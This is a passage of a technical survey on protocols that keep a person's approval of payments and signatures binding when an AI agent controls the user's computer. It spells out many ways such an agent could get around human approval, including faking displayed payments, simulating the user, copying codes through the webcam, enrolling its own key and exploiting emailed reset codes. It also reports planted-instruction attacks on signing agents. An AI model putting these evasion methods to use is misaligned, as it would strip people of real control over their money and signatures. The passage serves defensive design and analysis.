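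All three methods are safe for only one message. If the bank used the same transparency twice, the agent could compare the two screen images. Only the squares where the picture had changed would differ, so the agent could learn where on the transparency the message goes.

For repeated use, Naor and Pinkas draw a grid at a random position on the transparency and use each cell for one message. The bank fills the rest of the screen image with random dots. Suppose each message takes 100 × 40 pixels, and the grid has ten rows and ten columns and can start at any of 200 × 200 positions. The transparency then measures 1,200 × 600 pixels and lasts for 100 messages, each with the same bound as before. An agent that kept submitting payments could use up the transparency.

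The user also has to keep the transparency secret. Naor and Pinkas warn of a hidden camera behind the user, and on a laptop the agent may control a webcam that faces the user as they lift the transparency to the screen. The proofs also assume that the image does not change once the transparency is in place. Printing the image first would ensure this, but it would cost money and be less convenient. The bounds also depend on how many wrong pixels people overlook, which Naor and Pinkas leave to experiments.

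The same paper also describes a way to prove who the user is, but this would not protect the payment. The transparency has squares in ten colours, and the bank asks for the colours of a few of them. Someone guessing four squares has one chance in 10,000 of being right, but the agent can get the answer from the user by displaying the bank's question under the words "Confirm €50 to Alice". It can then pass on that answer to approve the €500 payment.

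### Vouching for data and carrying it

A phone that scans a barcode on a screen may trust the data because of which device displayed it. Or it may use the barcode only to receive the data, and trust that data no more than anything else that arrives over the internet. Seeing-Is-Believing depends on the first kind of trust. The phone accepts the key because the user pointed the phone at a machine they had reason to trust.

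A barcode on a screen can't be trusted to describe the real request if the agent controls the screen. Suppose the bank is holding a €500 request, and the laptop is supposed to display a barcode describing it, but the agent displays a barcode for "€50 to Alice" instead. The phone reads the barcode correctly and shows "€50 to Alice", and the user approves. If the phone sends back only "yes", the bank will approve the €500 request.

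The agent could do more lasting damage when the user first sets up the phone. If the phone learns the bank's key from a barcode on the laptop, the agent can replace it with a barcode containing the hash of its own key. The phone will then accept whatever the agent signs as coming from the bank. The user could avoid this by scanning the barcode from a machine in a bank branch.

If a visual channel only carries data, the receiver needs another reason to trust the data, such as a digital signature. *Decryptable to Your Eyes* (2011) describes a scheme in which the server sends a confirmation page with a QR code containing the transaction details and the server's signature. The user photographs the code, and a phone app checks the signature with the server's public key. If the signature is valid and the user is satisfied with the details, they enter a password or other credential to confirm the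 transaction.

If the agent displays the bank's code for the €500 payment unchanged, the phone shows €500 and the stranger's account. If it alters the code, the signature check fails. If it displays nothing, the user confirms nothing. The agent could still submit a real request for €50 to Alice alongside the €500 request, and show the user only the code for the €50. If the user then typed a password that works for any payment into the laptop, the agent could use it to confirm the €500. The confirmation must therefore be valid only for the transaction shown on the phone.

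Cryptocurrency users get this by having the trusted device sign the transaction itself. They keep their private keys on an offline signer, a device with no network connection, and prepare payments on a "watch-only" wallet, which can see balances but has no private keys. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *ERC-4527*, proposed a standard way for the two to communicate, although the proposal is now marked as stagnant. The exchange in Ethereum's *ERC-4527* has four steps, and the first three use QR codes:

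1. The signer gives the wallet its public key information, so that the wallet can work out addresses and look up balances.
2. The wallet prepares an unsigned transaction and shows it to the signer.
3. The signer signs the transaction and shows the signature to the wallet.
4. The wallet adds the signature to the transaction and broadcasts it.

According to Blockchain Commons, the largest QR code holds 2,953 bytes. That is nearly 350 times as much as a Seeing-Is-Believing barcode, but many transactions need more, so wallets split the data over an animated series of codes. The Blockchain Commons format uses fountain codes, which let the camera start recording at any point in the series. BSV Blockchain describes a simpler format with numbered frames in a fixed order, and specifies that authenticity and confidentiality depend on the data inside the codes, not on how the codes are sent.

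The code in step 2 is unsigned, and the signer doesn't need to verify who wrote it. Suppose the agent controls the wallet and displays "€50 to Alice" on the laptop. If the agent sends the signer a transaction for €500 to a stranger, the signer decodes it and displays €500 and the stranger's address, and a user who reads this will refuse. If the agent sends a transaction for €50 to Alice, the user approves, but the resulting signature is valid only for that transaction, so the agent can't use it for the €500 one. The agent can still discard the signature on its way back.

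The signer has to be able to show the payment details on its own screen, and the user has to read them there. If the signer displayed only a hash of the transaction, the user would have to look at the laptop to learn what it stood for, and the agent could display "€50 to Alice" there even if the transaction paid someone else.

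## What matching strings prove when the agent holds one end

A short authentication string protects two honest machines from an attacker between them. In an approval step, the attacker may control one of the two machines, or the only screen that shows the person one of the strings. What a match proves then depends on which machine produced each string and how that string reached the person.

### Comparing the phone with the laptop

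Suppose the user pairs their phone with the laptop that runs the agent. The laptop sends the phone a message, and both devices show the same six digits. An outsider on the radio link had about a one-in-a-million chance of altering the message unnoticed, so the phone almost certainly holds what the laptop sent.

The agent can mislead the user without breaking this protection. It can follow the protocol correctly and send the phone "Pay €50 to Alice?" while the bank holds a request for €500 to a stranger. The strings match because the phone and the laptop hold the same text, but the comparison doesn't check that text against the bank's request or what the user asked for. If the phone sends back a bare "yes", the agent can use it to approve the €500.

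The pairing does stop a neighbour's computer from posing as the laptop, but that is all it does.

### Reading the bank's string on the laptop

It seems better to pair the phone with the bank, which is honest. The bank's website shows one string, the phone shows another, and the user compares them. But the website appears on the laptop, where the agent decides what the screen shows. The agent can pose as the bank in Vaudenay's protocol:

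```
1.  agent → phone    a false message and a commitment to R_A′
2.  phone → agent    R_B
3.  agent → phone    the opening of the commitment, revealing R_A′
4.  agent → screen   R_A′ ⊕ R_B, labelled "Your bank's code"
```

The false message could be the agent's own public key, presented as the bank's. When the user had the bank's real string, the agent could make the two independent strings match only by luck. Here the user never sees the bank's string. The agent took part in the phone's session, so it can compute the phone's string and display it, and the strings the user compares will always match.

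A longer string does not help, because the agent isn't guessing it and could copy a full 256-bit digest just as easily. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't help either, since the first attempt succeeds. An encrypted connection to the bank's website protects the page only as far as the browser, and the agent can change what the browser displays. Deriving the string from a secret key would also fail, because the agent shares that key with the phone.

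Vaudenay's theorem still holds, but it applies only if the bank's string arrives over a channel the agent cannot forge, and the agent can forge what the laptop's screen shows.

Sending the string the other way has the same weakness. If the user types the phone's string into the bank's website, the agent can open its own session with the bank, posing as the phone, and work out which string the bank expects. It then submits that string in place of the one the user typed, and the bank records the agent's key as the user's.

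*PakeMail* (Vazquez Sandoval, Atashpendar and colleagues, 2021) describes a spoken version of this trick. An impostor who doesn't know the victim's string asks the victim to read it aloud first, then says that it matches. Making the other person read first would catch this impostor, but not an agent that had run the session itself, because the agent would know the string and could have a synthetic voice read it.

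### Getting the string by another path

Now suppose the user gets the bank's string from a letter, from a display in a branch, or by calling the number on their bank card without going through the laptop. The user then has the string the bank actually computed, so the agent again succeeds only if two independent strings happen to match. The chance of that in a single attempt is about 2^−k, or one in a million for 20 bits, even if the laptop carries all the other messages.

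Because a letter takes days to arrive, the agent has time to keep restarting its session with the phone to try to make the two strings match. The phone can prevent this by keeping its first session open and refusing to start another.

The string also has to authenticate the right message. If the bank's string reaches the phone safely, the phone can be confident that it has the bank's message. But to enrol the phone, the bank has to know that the public key it received is the phone's. At a counter or on a call, the user can read the phone's string to the clerk or, if the protocol's string covers both keys, say whether the bank's string matches the phone's. If the bank sends its string by letter, the user might have only the laptop to reply with, and the agent would report a match whatever the user said.

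A letter can still work if it contains a secret. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that enrolment needs either a path from the device on which the agent cannot forge messages or a path to the device on which it cannot read them. In their construction for the second case, the bank sends the phone a temporary private key. The phone uses this key to sign its own new public key and returns the result through the laptop. The agent can't substitute another public key because it doesn't have the temporary key needed to sign it. A bank could print the temporary key as a barcode for the phone to scan, as long as the laptop's webcam never captures it.

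Replacing the temporary key with six secret digits would be unsafe. If the phone used them to compute a check value for its public key, the agent could try all million codes until one gave the same value, then use that code to enrol its own key. Password-authenticated key exchange avoids this problem by letting two parties turn a short shared secret into a strong key while limiting an attacker to about one guess per run. Vazquez Sandoval and colleagues propose using it for email instead of comparing strings by eye.

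### Pairing with the wrong device

When the user compares the phone with the laptop, a match shows that those two devices are connected only if the laptop displays its own string. If it displays another computer's string, the phone may be connected to that computer instead. This is called misbinding, and an attacker can cause it without learning the key. *Formal verification of misbinding attacks on secure device pairing and bootstrapping* (Peltonen, Sethi and Aura, 2020) defines misbinding as one party being wrong about who is at the other end because one of the intended parties behaved maliciously.

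*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, demonstrated the attack on Bluetooth's six-digit comparison. A user wants to pair a phone, A, with a device, B, whose screen an attacker controls. The attacker hides a third device, C, within radio range, gives it the name the user expects for B, and keeps B out of the phone's list of available devices. The phone runs the protocol with C, and B displays C's six digits. The user sees matching numbers and confirms, the attacker confirms on C, and the phone and C then share a key. The attack needed only a full-screen app on B, which received the digits over mobile data. C could be an ordinary, uncompromised device.

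Internet protocols prevent misbinding by making each side name its intended peer and check that the other side agrees. This does not work for pairing because the user knows the device only as the one on the table. A protocol can't put that into a message, and the user usually doesn't know a serial number or key to check instead.

Sethi and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. They modelled physical access to a device as a private channel between it and the user, and modelled a compromised device by giving the attacker this channel. If two devices share a key and the user physically controls at least one of them, the user should have intended to pair those two, unless the user is compromised or both devices are.

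ProVerif found violations in two of Bluetooth's pairing modes and in Wi-Fi Direct. The attack had five variants, four of which differ in which device starts the pairing and whether C is compromised. In the fifth, two honest users each try to pair a good device with a compromised one, and the two good devices end up connected to each other. An earlier analysis by Jia and Hsu concluded that Bluetooth's numeric comparison respects the user's intention, but it used a subtly different definition.

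The researchers also attacked EAP-NOOB, a protocol for registering new devices with an online server, which is closer to enrolling a phone with a bank. The user shows a code from the server to a new camera. If the camera is compromised, it can pass a picture of the code to the attacker, whose own camera then joins the user's account. The attack works even though the server is honest and has a valid web certificate. A bank's certificate would likewise let the user verify that the bank is genuine, but the bank could not use it to check whose phone it was enrolling.

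Sethi and colleagues find the practical harm hard to specify, and note that a compromised device could often do nearly as much by accepting the pairing and relaying messages. The harm is clearer for payment approvals. If a user tries to enrol a compromised tablet, the tablet can display a code from the attacker's phone. That phone can then approve payments, and could continue to do so after the user threw the tablet away.

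Their proposed remedies give the user or server something to check:

- The manufacturer can print a serial number or key fingerprint on the device, for the user to compare with what the protocol reports.
- A light or port under the control of trusted hardware can show which physical device is responding. Two devices can also compare their locations or pictures of their surroundings.
- The owner can keep a list of their devices and check each newly paired one against it. The researchers consider this "asset tracking" the most practical remedy.

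A certificate from the manufacturer makes these checks stronger, because an attacker can build a fake device that reports a copied serial number. IETF's *RFC 9140* (2021), the later specification of EAP-NOOB, acknowledges the vulnerability and also recommends asset tracking and certification. It adds that a standard way to communicate directly with a device's trusted hardware would help but rarely exists. Misbinding also affects TLS, the protocol that secures websites, when devices present bare public keys instead of certificates.

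For approvals, the bank could send a letter with the model and serial number of each newly enrolled phone before accepting payments from it. Attestation could confirm that the key is in a genuine phone, but the attacker's phone may be genuine too.

### Enrolling once and signing each action

Vaudenay's suggestion of using a short string once, to authenticate a key, could work as follows in the example:

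1. The phone creates a key pair and sends the public key to the bank through the laptop, using a short-string protocol.
2. The user calls the bank and reads out the phone's string. If it matches, the bank records the key.
3. For each payment, the bank sends a request through the laptop with the payee, the amount and a unique number.
4. The phone displays the request and signs it if the user agrees.
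5. The bank checks the signature against the request it is holding.

As with an offline signer, the signature is valid only for the request the phone displayed, so the agent can't use it for a different payment. The user has no more strings to compare.

The agent therefore has more to gain by attacking enrolment. Kodathala and colleagues describe "enrollment squatting", in which an agent registers its own key for a user who doesn't have one yet and then approves its own requests. Their gateway prevents this by requiring a one-time token, delivered out of band, before it accepts a user's first key. They checked the design with Tamarin, another program for analysing protocols. When they dropped the assumption that only the device's holder could enrol the first key, Tamarin found this attack, and four of the previously proved properties no longer held.

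Emailing the token defeats its purpose if the agent can read the user's inbox. Breckenridge and colleagues tested agents with access to email and a browser but no login details for the user's Amazon account. With five of the ten models tested, malicious emails got the agent to reset the account's password using a code sent to the inbox in at least one of 50 runs per model. A bank that used emailed codes to enrol replacements for lost phones would be exposed to a similar attack. Vaudenay suggested using short strings to restore a secure connection after someone's long-term keys have been compromised, and a user could enrol a new phone in the same way.

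As Breckenridge and colleagues suggest, users can also avoid the problem by enrolling the phone while the laptop is still trustworthy, before they give an agent access to it.

### Why not compare a new string for every payment?

Comparing a fresh string for each payment would probably do more harm than good, though it does have an advantage over relying on one enrolment. If the bank enrols the wrong key, the agent can approve every later payment, whereas a failed comparison would affect only one.

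Each comparison gives the agent another chance to get a false message through. With 20-bit strings and one attempt per payment, its chance of succeeding at least once over 1,000 payments would be about one in a thousand, compared with one in a million for a single enrolment. If it could hold strings back and mix sessions freely, Vaudenay's upper bound on that chance would rise to 1,000 · 1,000 / 2^20, or about 95%. Forging a signature would remain infeasible however many payments the user made.

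The bank would also need a way to get each string to the user without going through the agent. Few people would call their bank before each payment, so there would be pressure to show the string on the laptop, where the agent can always make it match. The string contains no information about the payment, so the user would still have to read the payee and amount on the phone.

Each approval needs to be fresh, or the agent could reuse a signature for €50 to Alice to pay her again. The unique number in the bank's request prevents this without any effort from the user. Kodathala and colleagues also make approvals expire and allow each to be used only once. To guard against a mistaken enrolment, the bank could occasionally repeat the comparison and check the key's full fingerprint, for example when the user visits a branch.

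## Which channels make approval secure

The agent can get the €500 request accepted in place of the €50 one when the user compares strings on the laptop, but not when an enrolled phone displays and signs each payment. Working through attacks one at a time shows this, but it can't rule out a cleverer protocol that would make approval on the laptop secure. Two papers prove in general which arrangements of channels allow a secure protocol, based on who can send messages to whom and how well each channel is protected.

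### What a person can do with a device

In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) model a person, a dishonest terminal, an honest service and a trusted device, with online banking and internet voting in mind. The person can send, receive and compare messages, join them, pick out parts of them, and make up random values, but can't encrypt, hash or sign anything. The model puts no limit on the person's memory, which makes the impossibility results stronger. The working protocols require the person to remember at most three items and the names of the other parties.

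The person has no direct link to the service. Every link to or from the terminal is insecure, but any link between the device and the person or the service is secure. The device can be as simple as a printed sheet of codes, and it may share keys with the service from the start.

If the person and the device have no direct link in either direction, and the person starts with no secrets, no protocol can provide an authentic or a confidential channel between the person and the service. The person can reach the device and the service only through the terminal, which can impersonate them to the person and the person to them. A security chip inside the laptop, with no screen or button of its own, is in this position. Even if it protects the user's signing key perfectly, the agent can ask it to sign the €500 request as easily as the user can ask it to sign the €50 one.

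If the person and the device do have a link, what is possible depends on the other links. A "route" in this table may pass through several parties, including the terminal:

| Goal | Links needed | Smallest arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Person sends the service any message, secretly | Person → device, and a route from device to service | 3 |
| Person sends the service any message, authentically | A route from person to service, a link in either direction between person and device, and at least one link into the device and one out of it | 6 |
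| Service sends the person any message, secretly | Device → person, and a route from service to device | 3 |
| Service sends the person any message, authentically | As for the person's authentic messages, but with a route from service to person | 6 |
| Person securely picks from a prearranged list | Device → person and a route from person to service, or person → device and a route from device to service | 4 |
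| Service securely picks from a prearranged list | Device → person and a route from service to person, or person → device and a route from the service back to itself through both device and person | 7 |

Basin and colleagues proved the impossible cases by hand. They wrote protocols for the possible cases and used Tamarin to verify the protocols for any number of sessions running at once.

Approving a payment requires the second row, because the agent already knows the payment and only has to be kept from changing it. The difference between "any message" and "a prearranged list" matters here. In some internet voting schemes, each voter receives a sheet by post with a random code beside each candidate's name and types the code for their choice. The terminal can't tell which candidate the code stands for, and it doesn't know the codes for the others. A bank can't print a code for every possible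 payee and amount. If it prints a list of general-purpose codes instead, the user types "€50 to Alice" and the next code, and the agent sends the bank "€500" and a stranger's account with the same code. The sheet has no link into it, so nothing on it can depend on this payment. (Naor and Pinkas's printed transparency escapes this limit because laying it over the screen gives it an input.)

Six smallest arrangements meet the conditions in the second row:

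| Route | How the user could approve the payment |
|---|---|
| person → device → service | Enter it on a device with its own connection to the bank |
| person → device → terminal → service | Enter it on a device that protects it and sends it through the laptop |
| person → device → person → terminal → service | Enter it on an unconnected device, then copy a code from the device to the laptop |
| person → terminal → device → person → terminal → service | Enter it on the laptop, read it on the device, then copy the device's code to the laptop |
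| person → terminal → service → device → person → terminal → service | Enter it on the laptop, read it on a device that the bank contacts directly, then copy the code to the laptop |
| person → terminal → device → person → terminal → device → service | Enter it on the laptop, read it on the device, then return the code to the device through the laptop, after which the device informs the bank |

In the fourth arrangement, the user types "€50 to Alice" into the laptop, which passes it to the device. The device displays the payment and a code computed from the payment and a key it shares with the bank. If the details are right, the user types the code into the laptop. The bank recomputes the code from the payment it received and checks that it matches the one the user typed. If the agent gave the device a €500 payment instead, the user sees €500 and doesn't type in the code. If it gave the device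 the €50 payment but sent the bank the €500 one, the code won't match the payment the bank received.

A real device's place in the table depends on whether it is honest. Schläpfer (2016), in *Secure End-to-End Communication in Remote Internet Voting*, gives the example of a bank that sends verification messages by text. If the phone and the mobile network are honest, the phone is a trusted device and the fifth arrangement applies. If the phone may be compromised, it counts as part of the terminal, and the user has no trusted device.

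### Defining a secure approval

Basin and colleagues asked how a person can send a message. Breckenridge and colleagues start with a person approving a request that the agent may have chosen. They call their goal "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning that the agent cannot remove the human's approval from the process.

The protocols have three parts. *Enrolment* gives the service a key for checking approvals. *Approval* of a message m gives the service a proof, such as a digital signature. *Verification* is a calculation that accepts or rejects a proof for a given message. When the person receives a request, they decide yes or no, and if yes, they send whatever reply the protocol calls for. The person has approved m only if they received a request for m and decided yes.

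A protocol must then satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the person says yes to m, the service ends up with a proof of m that passes verification.
- **Approval-binding:** whatever the agent does, it can't produce a proof that passes verification for a message the person has not approved.

Completeness is required because, without it, a service that refused every payment would count as secure. Approval-binding has to hold against an agent that can run any program on the terminal, interfere with the other channels as far as their protection allows, and open any number of approval sessions at once. It must hold whichever requests the person approves, so a hundred approvals of other payments can't help the agent get the €500 payment accepted. The agent is also active during enrolment, so a protocol that lets it register its own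 key is not secure.

### Why a person, a terminal and a service are not enough

No complete protocol is approval-binding if the only parties are a person, a terminal and a service. Breckenridge and colleagues prove this by describing an attack that works on every such protocol, adapting the proof from Basin and colleagues' work.

Take any complete protocol. It includes instructions for the terminal and instructions for the person. The agent runs both sets on the laptop, so that a simulated user sits where the real one should be:

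1. During enrolment, the agent delivers everything meant for the user to the simulated user, and treats the simulated user's replies as if someone had typed them.
2. It submits the €500 payment and starts the approval.
3. When the request arrives, it gives it to the simulated user along with the decision "yes".
4. The simulated user produces the reply that the protocol prescribes, and the laptop sends it to the bank.

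The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received from an honest laptop and a user who approved. Completeness requires the bank to accept in that case, so it also accepts here. The real user saw no request and approved nothing, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

The attack would work even if users could compute signatures in their heads, because they start with no secret, and any secret they acquire later either arrives through the laptop or is made up by the simulated user instead.

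The proof no longer applies if the user already has a secret, but a password is little help because the agent learns it the first time the user types it. Basin and colleagues show that secrets shared in advance can work if each one has a fixed meaning. The user and the bank would have to agree that a particular random value stands for "€50 to Alice", and use it only once. They consider this of little practical interest because people would read such values from a sheet, and they already count a sheet as a device in their model.

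The proof also assumes that the agent can do whatever the protocol asks of the user. The agent could not simulate the user's answer to a puzzle that only humans could solve, but it could pass the puzzle to the real user under a false label, as it could with the bank's question about coloured squares on a transparency.

### The two conditions

Adding a trusted device helps only if the agent can't stand in for it, or for the person using it. Breckenridge and colleagues allow each of the four channels (device to person, person to device, service to device and device to service) to be insecure, authentic, confidential, secure or missing. The terminal can still carry messages among all of them. Their Theorem 7 states that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists *if and only if* both rows of this table contain at least one true statement:

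| Between | Either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Person and device | The channel from device to person is confidential or secure | The channel from person to device is authentic or secure |
| Device and service | The channel from service to device is confidential or secure | The channel from device to service is authentic or secure |

The second row is the enrolment condition, which a visit to the bank or a letter with a temporary key can satisfy. The first row adds that, for each approval, the device must be able either to show the person something the agent can't read or to receive something from the person that the agent can't forge.

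Both conditions are necessary, and the argument again uses simulated parties. If the first row fails, the agent can read everything the device shows and forge everything the person sends to it. The agent connects a simulated user to the real device and has that user approve, and the device signs. If the second row fails, the agent also simulates the device, and the service enrols the simulated device's key. The real device's security then doesn't help, because the service has never been in contact with it.

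Breckenridge and colleagues show that the conditions are sufficient by giving one enrolment procedure for each entry in the second row and one approval procedure for each entry in the first. Any enrolment procedure works with any approval procedure. In all four combinations, the device holds a signing key, and the proof is its signature on the request. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, so the bank can show the proof to a third party. A code computed from a key that the device shares with the bank wouldn't allow this, since the bank could have computed the code itself.

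### Approval by typed code

Approval by code suits a device whose screen the agent can't read. The bank's request travels to the device through the laptop. The device generates a random code, stores it with the request, and shows both. To approve, the user sends the request and code back through the laptop, and the device signs the request if they match the stored pair.

If the agent forwards the real request, the device shows a €500 payment to a stranger's account with the code 482913. The user doesn't type the code and the agent doesn't know it, so the device never signs. If the agent forwards "€50 to Alice" instead, the user types the accompanying code, but the resulting signature covers only the €50 payment.

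This procedure tolerates forged requests. The agent might get the device to display "€50 to Alice, code 111111". If the user types 111111, they have approved a payment to Alice, but the device signs nothing because the code matches no record.

The proof treats the payment and its code as one message, which the agent can block but not edit. On a real screen, the agent may be able to cover the line with the payee and amount while leaving the code visible. The user might then type 482913 believing it belonged to Alice's payment, and the agent would not have needed to read the code.

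The model also rules out guessing random values and forging signatures, so it gives no probabilities of the kind Vaudenay calculated for short strings. With a six-digit code, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance per guess. The device would have to limit wrong guesses across all requests, because the agent could otherwise keep guessing by opening new requests.

### Approval by confirmed message

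Approval by message works when the user can give the device input that the agent can't forge. In the basic form of this method, the device doesn't need a screen. The laptop displays a request, the user types the payment they approve on the device's keypad, and the device signs what they typed. If the laptop shows "€50 to Alice" while the bank is holding a request for €500, the user types "€50 to Alice", and the bank rejects the signature because it doesn't match the request.

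Most people would prefer pressing a button to typing an amount and a full account number for every payment. But a button sends only one bit, so it can convey that the user agrees but not what they agree to. If the user reads the request on the laptop and presses a button on a device without a display, the agent can show them the €50 payment while the device signs the €500 one. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore classify the button on its own as an insecure channel, even though the agent can't press it. If the device has a screen where the agent can't draw or imitate a request, and shows the payment there before signing it, the screen and the button together form an authentic channel for messages of any length.

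Approval can still fail if the payment changes after the customer checks it. Schläpfer examined a bank's smart-card reader with its own screen and keypad. The customer enters a payment on the computer, checks it on the reader's screen and types a PIN, and the card signs the payment. The parties have all the links they need, but analysis with Tamarin revealed an attack. The agent waits until the customer has checked "€50 to Alice", then sends the reader a €500 payment before the customer enters the PIN. The reader now displays €500, but the customer has finished checking and enters the PIN, so the card signs the €500 payment.

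In Schläpfer's fix, the reader shows a random code with each payment, and the customer must enter it along with the PIN. Tamarin verified the revised protocol. The code shown with the €50 payment won't authorize the €500 one, and a customer who looks up for the new code has another chance to notice the change. Kodathala and colleagues address part of the problem in software, using an approval page that never redraws a request already on the screen.

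Both characterizations establish only that a secure protocol exists for an arrangement. As the attack shows, a designer can still choose an insecure protocol for it.

### Why an authentic display is not enough

Short authentication strings need a channel that is authentic, but it doesn't have to be secret. It is safe for the agent to learn the bank's string as the clerk says it aloud, because by then it is too late to choose a message that matches it. For approvals, however, a screen the agent can't alter may not be enough.

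Suppose the user's device has such a screen, but the agent can read it, perhaps through the laptop's webcam. The device shows "€500", the stranger's account and the code 482913. The user sees exactly what the bank is holding and refuses, but the agent reads the code and enters it on the laptop, and the device signs. If the protocol used a plain "yes" on the laptop instead of a code, the agent could approve the payment without seeing the screen.

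A string comparison shows the user, or the user's phone, what the bank sent. An approval starts with the screen, but it also has to send the user's decision back to the bank. The decision can return over a channel the agent can't forge, such as a button on the device, or it can include a secret that the agent couldn't read. The single bit that the user returns at the end of a pairing protocol needs protection for the same reason.

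Basin and colleagues' model assumes that every link between the person and the device is secure, so it can't express this distinction. Their protocol with the displayed code is safe under that assumption, but an agent that could read the device's screen would copy the code and approve the €500 payment.

A short string can still help with the second row of the theorem. Reading the phone's string to a bank clerk at enrolment in effect creates an authentic channel from the device to the service, apart from the small chance that the agent guessed the string. The string doesn't help with the first row, which concerns the user's decision on each payment.

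### Enrolment through attestation

Attestation lets the bank establish an authentic channel from the phone without a clerk or a letter. The bank needs to know that the private key for the public key it is enrolling exists only inside the trusted device. A bare public key arriving through the laptop is no evidence of this, since the agent could have generated the key pair itself.

The bank first sends a random challenge through the laptop. The phone creates a key pair in its secure hardware, which signs a statement that the key originated in genuine hardware and lists the rules for using it, such as requiring a fingerprint each time. The phone returns the public key with evidence tied to the challenge, so the agent can't substitute an old response. The bank then checks the chain of certificates from the signature to a root key belonging to the manufacturer or the maker of the operating system.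 The agent can read and block all of this, but it can't produce such a statement for a key it made in ordinary software.

Attestation covers only keys created inside the device. If the bank generates a secret and sends it to the phone, no hardware can prove that nobody copied it on the way. The bank would need to send it over a confidential channel, such as the letter with a temporary key.

The evidence also describes the device at only one moment, so the original statement remains valid even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system after enrolment. The statement identifies genuine hardware but not its owner. The question of ownership doesn't arise in the theorem, which includes only one person and one device. Breckenridge and colleagues treat matching a user to a phone as a separate task for the bank, which could, for example, have the phone collect biometric data during enrolment.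 Even then, the user could later hand the phone to someone else, and only a biometric check at every approval would stop that person from approving actions.

### When the person wants the agent to approve

So far we have assumed that the user cooperates with the bank. But people get tired of approving things, and some would gladly let the agent do it. For example, an employee who must approve every large payment for a company might give the agent a copy of the signing key. The employee might also want to be able to blame the agent if a payment later caused trouble.

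Breckenridge and colleagues call a set-up *weak* if it meets the theorem's conditions only when the person uses the device as intended, and *strong* if it meets them however the person behaves. If the person in a weak set-up gives an agent the means to approve, the service can't tell the agent's approval from the person's.

For the key, the difference depends on whether the user can get it out of the device:

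| Signing key | Reliable if the person is honest? | Reliable if the person may delegate? |
|---|---|---|
| Not attested | No | No |
| Attested, but the user can extract it | Yes | No |
| Attested, and the user cannot extract or share its use | Yes | Yes |

Many cryptocurrency wallets let owners write down a recovery phrase that can rebuild their keys. The phrase helps if the wallet breaks, but an owner can also type it into the laptop. A strong set-up can't have such backups, so a user who loses the phone must enrol a new one. A service also can't let users register a second device freely, because they might register one that the agent controls.

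The screen and buttons must meet the same standard. The set-up is weak at best if the user can switch off the fingerprint requirement or, on a system that relies on secret codes, leave the phone permanently mirrored to the laptop. The service must also be able to verify these properties. The analysis treats even an excellent screen as insecure if the device can't supply evidence of its quality.

A strong set-up doesn't force anyone to pay attention. An employee can press the button for every request the agent sends, or show the agent each secret code in turn. The definition counts both as approval because a person had to act each time. The employee could also build a machine to press the button, but Breckenridge and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that agents can't press buttons. They argue that building such a machine is a significant barrier, and that anyone who built one could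 hardly claim the agent acted without their knowledge.

A weak set-up is often enough for a user protecting their own €500, since they have little reason to defeat it. A strong one matters more to an employer, insurer or regulator, who may need evidence that a person approved an action and may not trust that person's word.

### What the model leaves out

Approval-binding requires that the person received the request and said yes, not that they understood it. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly set aside how a service words its requests and whether people read them. Kodathala and colleagues assume in their model that the person decides from the trusted part of the screen and ignores the agent's explanation. When they removed this assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent described a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". The phone's signature was valid and covered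 the real payment, but the person had approved it based on the agent's false description.

The definition also permits replay. Breckenridge and colleagues leave it to the service to prevent this with a unique number in each request, and Schläpfer suggests a counter that only goes up. Kodathala and colleagues proved that in their design each approval leads to at most one execution. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used, this guarantee failed, but the proof that the person had approved the action still held.

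The model also doesn't protect a series of approvals as a whole. Suppose the user approves a €500 transfer from savings to a current account, then a €500 rent payment from that account. The agent can withhold the first approval and deliver the second, which leaves the account overdrawn, or deliver both in the wrong order. The protocol still meets its definition because the user approved each action. To prevent this, the bank could combine the two transfers into a single request, or refuse the rent payment until the transfer from savings goes through.

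## Devices that display and confirm a transaction

The parts of a trusted device that matter for approvals are a display that shows the request, an input the person uses to agree, and a key that signs the answer. Smart cards usually had only the key.

### Smart cards without a screen

A smart card is a small computer, usually the size of a credit card, that signs messages for a PC without giving the PC its private key. In *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-cards*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1990) described an ideal card, which nobody sold at the time, with its own keyboard, display and clock and enough computing power for public-key cryptography. It was meant for someone who sits down at an unfamiliar workstation, perhaps a public terminal in a hotel, and lets it handle their files for the next hour. The card would identify the workstation on its display and, once the user had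 entered a PIN on the card, sign a certificate giving the workstation limited authority.

They also worked out what goes wrong when the card lacks certain parts. Without a clock, the card relies on the workstation for the time, and a workstation that gives a false time could obtain a certificate dated far in the future. Without a keyboard, the user types the PIN on the workstation, which can store it and reuse it while the card is inserted. A display can prevent this by showing a random number, which the user changes into the PIN by pressing "+" and "next digit" on the workstation, without revealing the PIN to it. Without a display, the card has no good way to identify the workstation to the user, and a single light is only a partial substitute.

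In 1999, most smart cards on the market had neither a keyboard nor a display. *Hand-Held Computers Can Be Better Smart Cards* (Balfanz and Felten, 1999) describes an attack on such a card. A user writes an email of support to the US president, but a malicious email program sends the card a confession to a murder plot to sign instead. The card signs the confession, and the signature might stand up in court.

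Balfanz and Felten replaced the card with a PalmPilot, a pocket computer with a touchscreen. The user entered the password on the PalmPilot, so it never reached the PC. Signing an email took about 5 seconds with a 512-bit key or 25 seconds with a 1,024-bit one. But the email program hashed the message on the PC and sent only the hash to the PalmPilot, so the prototype could not show the user the email, and a malicious program could still get the wrong message signed. For online shopping, they proposed that the pocket computer display the price and a description of the product before releasing any money.

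AI agents that sign software changes and documents face the same problem. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, point out that secure hardware stops an agent from leaking a key but can't distinguish a request the owner wants from one that someone planted in an email. They put software checks in front of the hardware. An owner who knows the exact document in advance registers its hash before the agent reads anything from outside, and the software rejects every other document. With the full set of checks, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 18.1% to zero in 144 trials.

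One check used a language model to judge whether each request matched the user's original instruction. The model approved a substitute document in all 60 trials in which the file had a plausible name, such as "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio therefore don't rely on this check, and refer any request without a registered hash to a person, who then needs a screen they can trust.

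### Card readers for online banking

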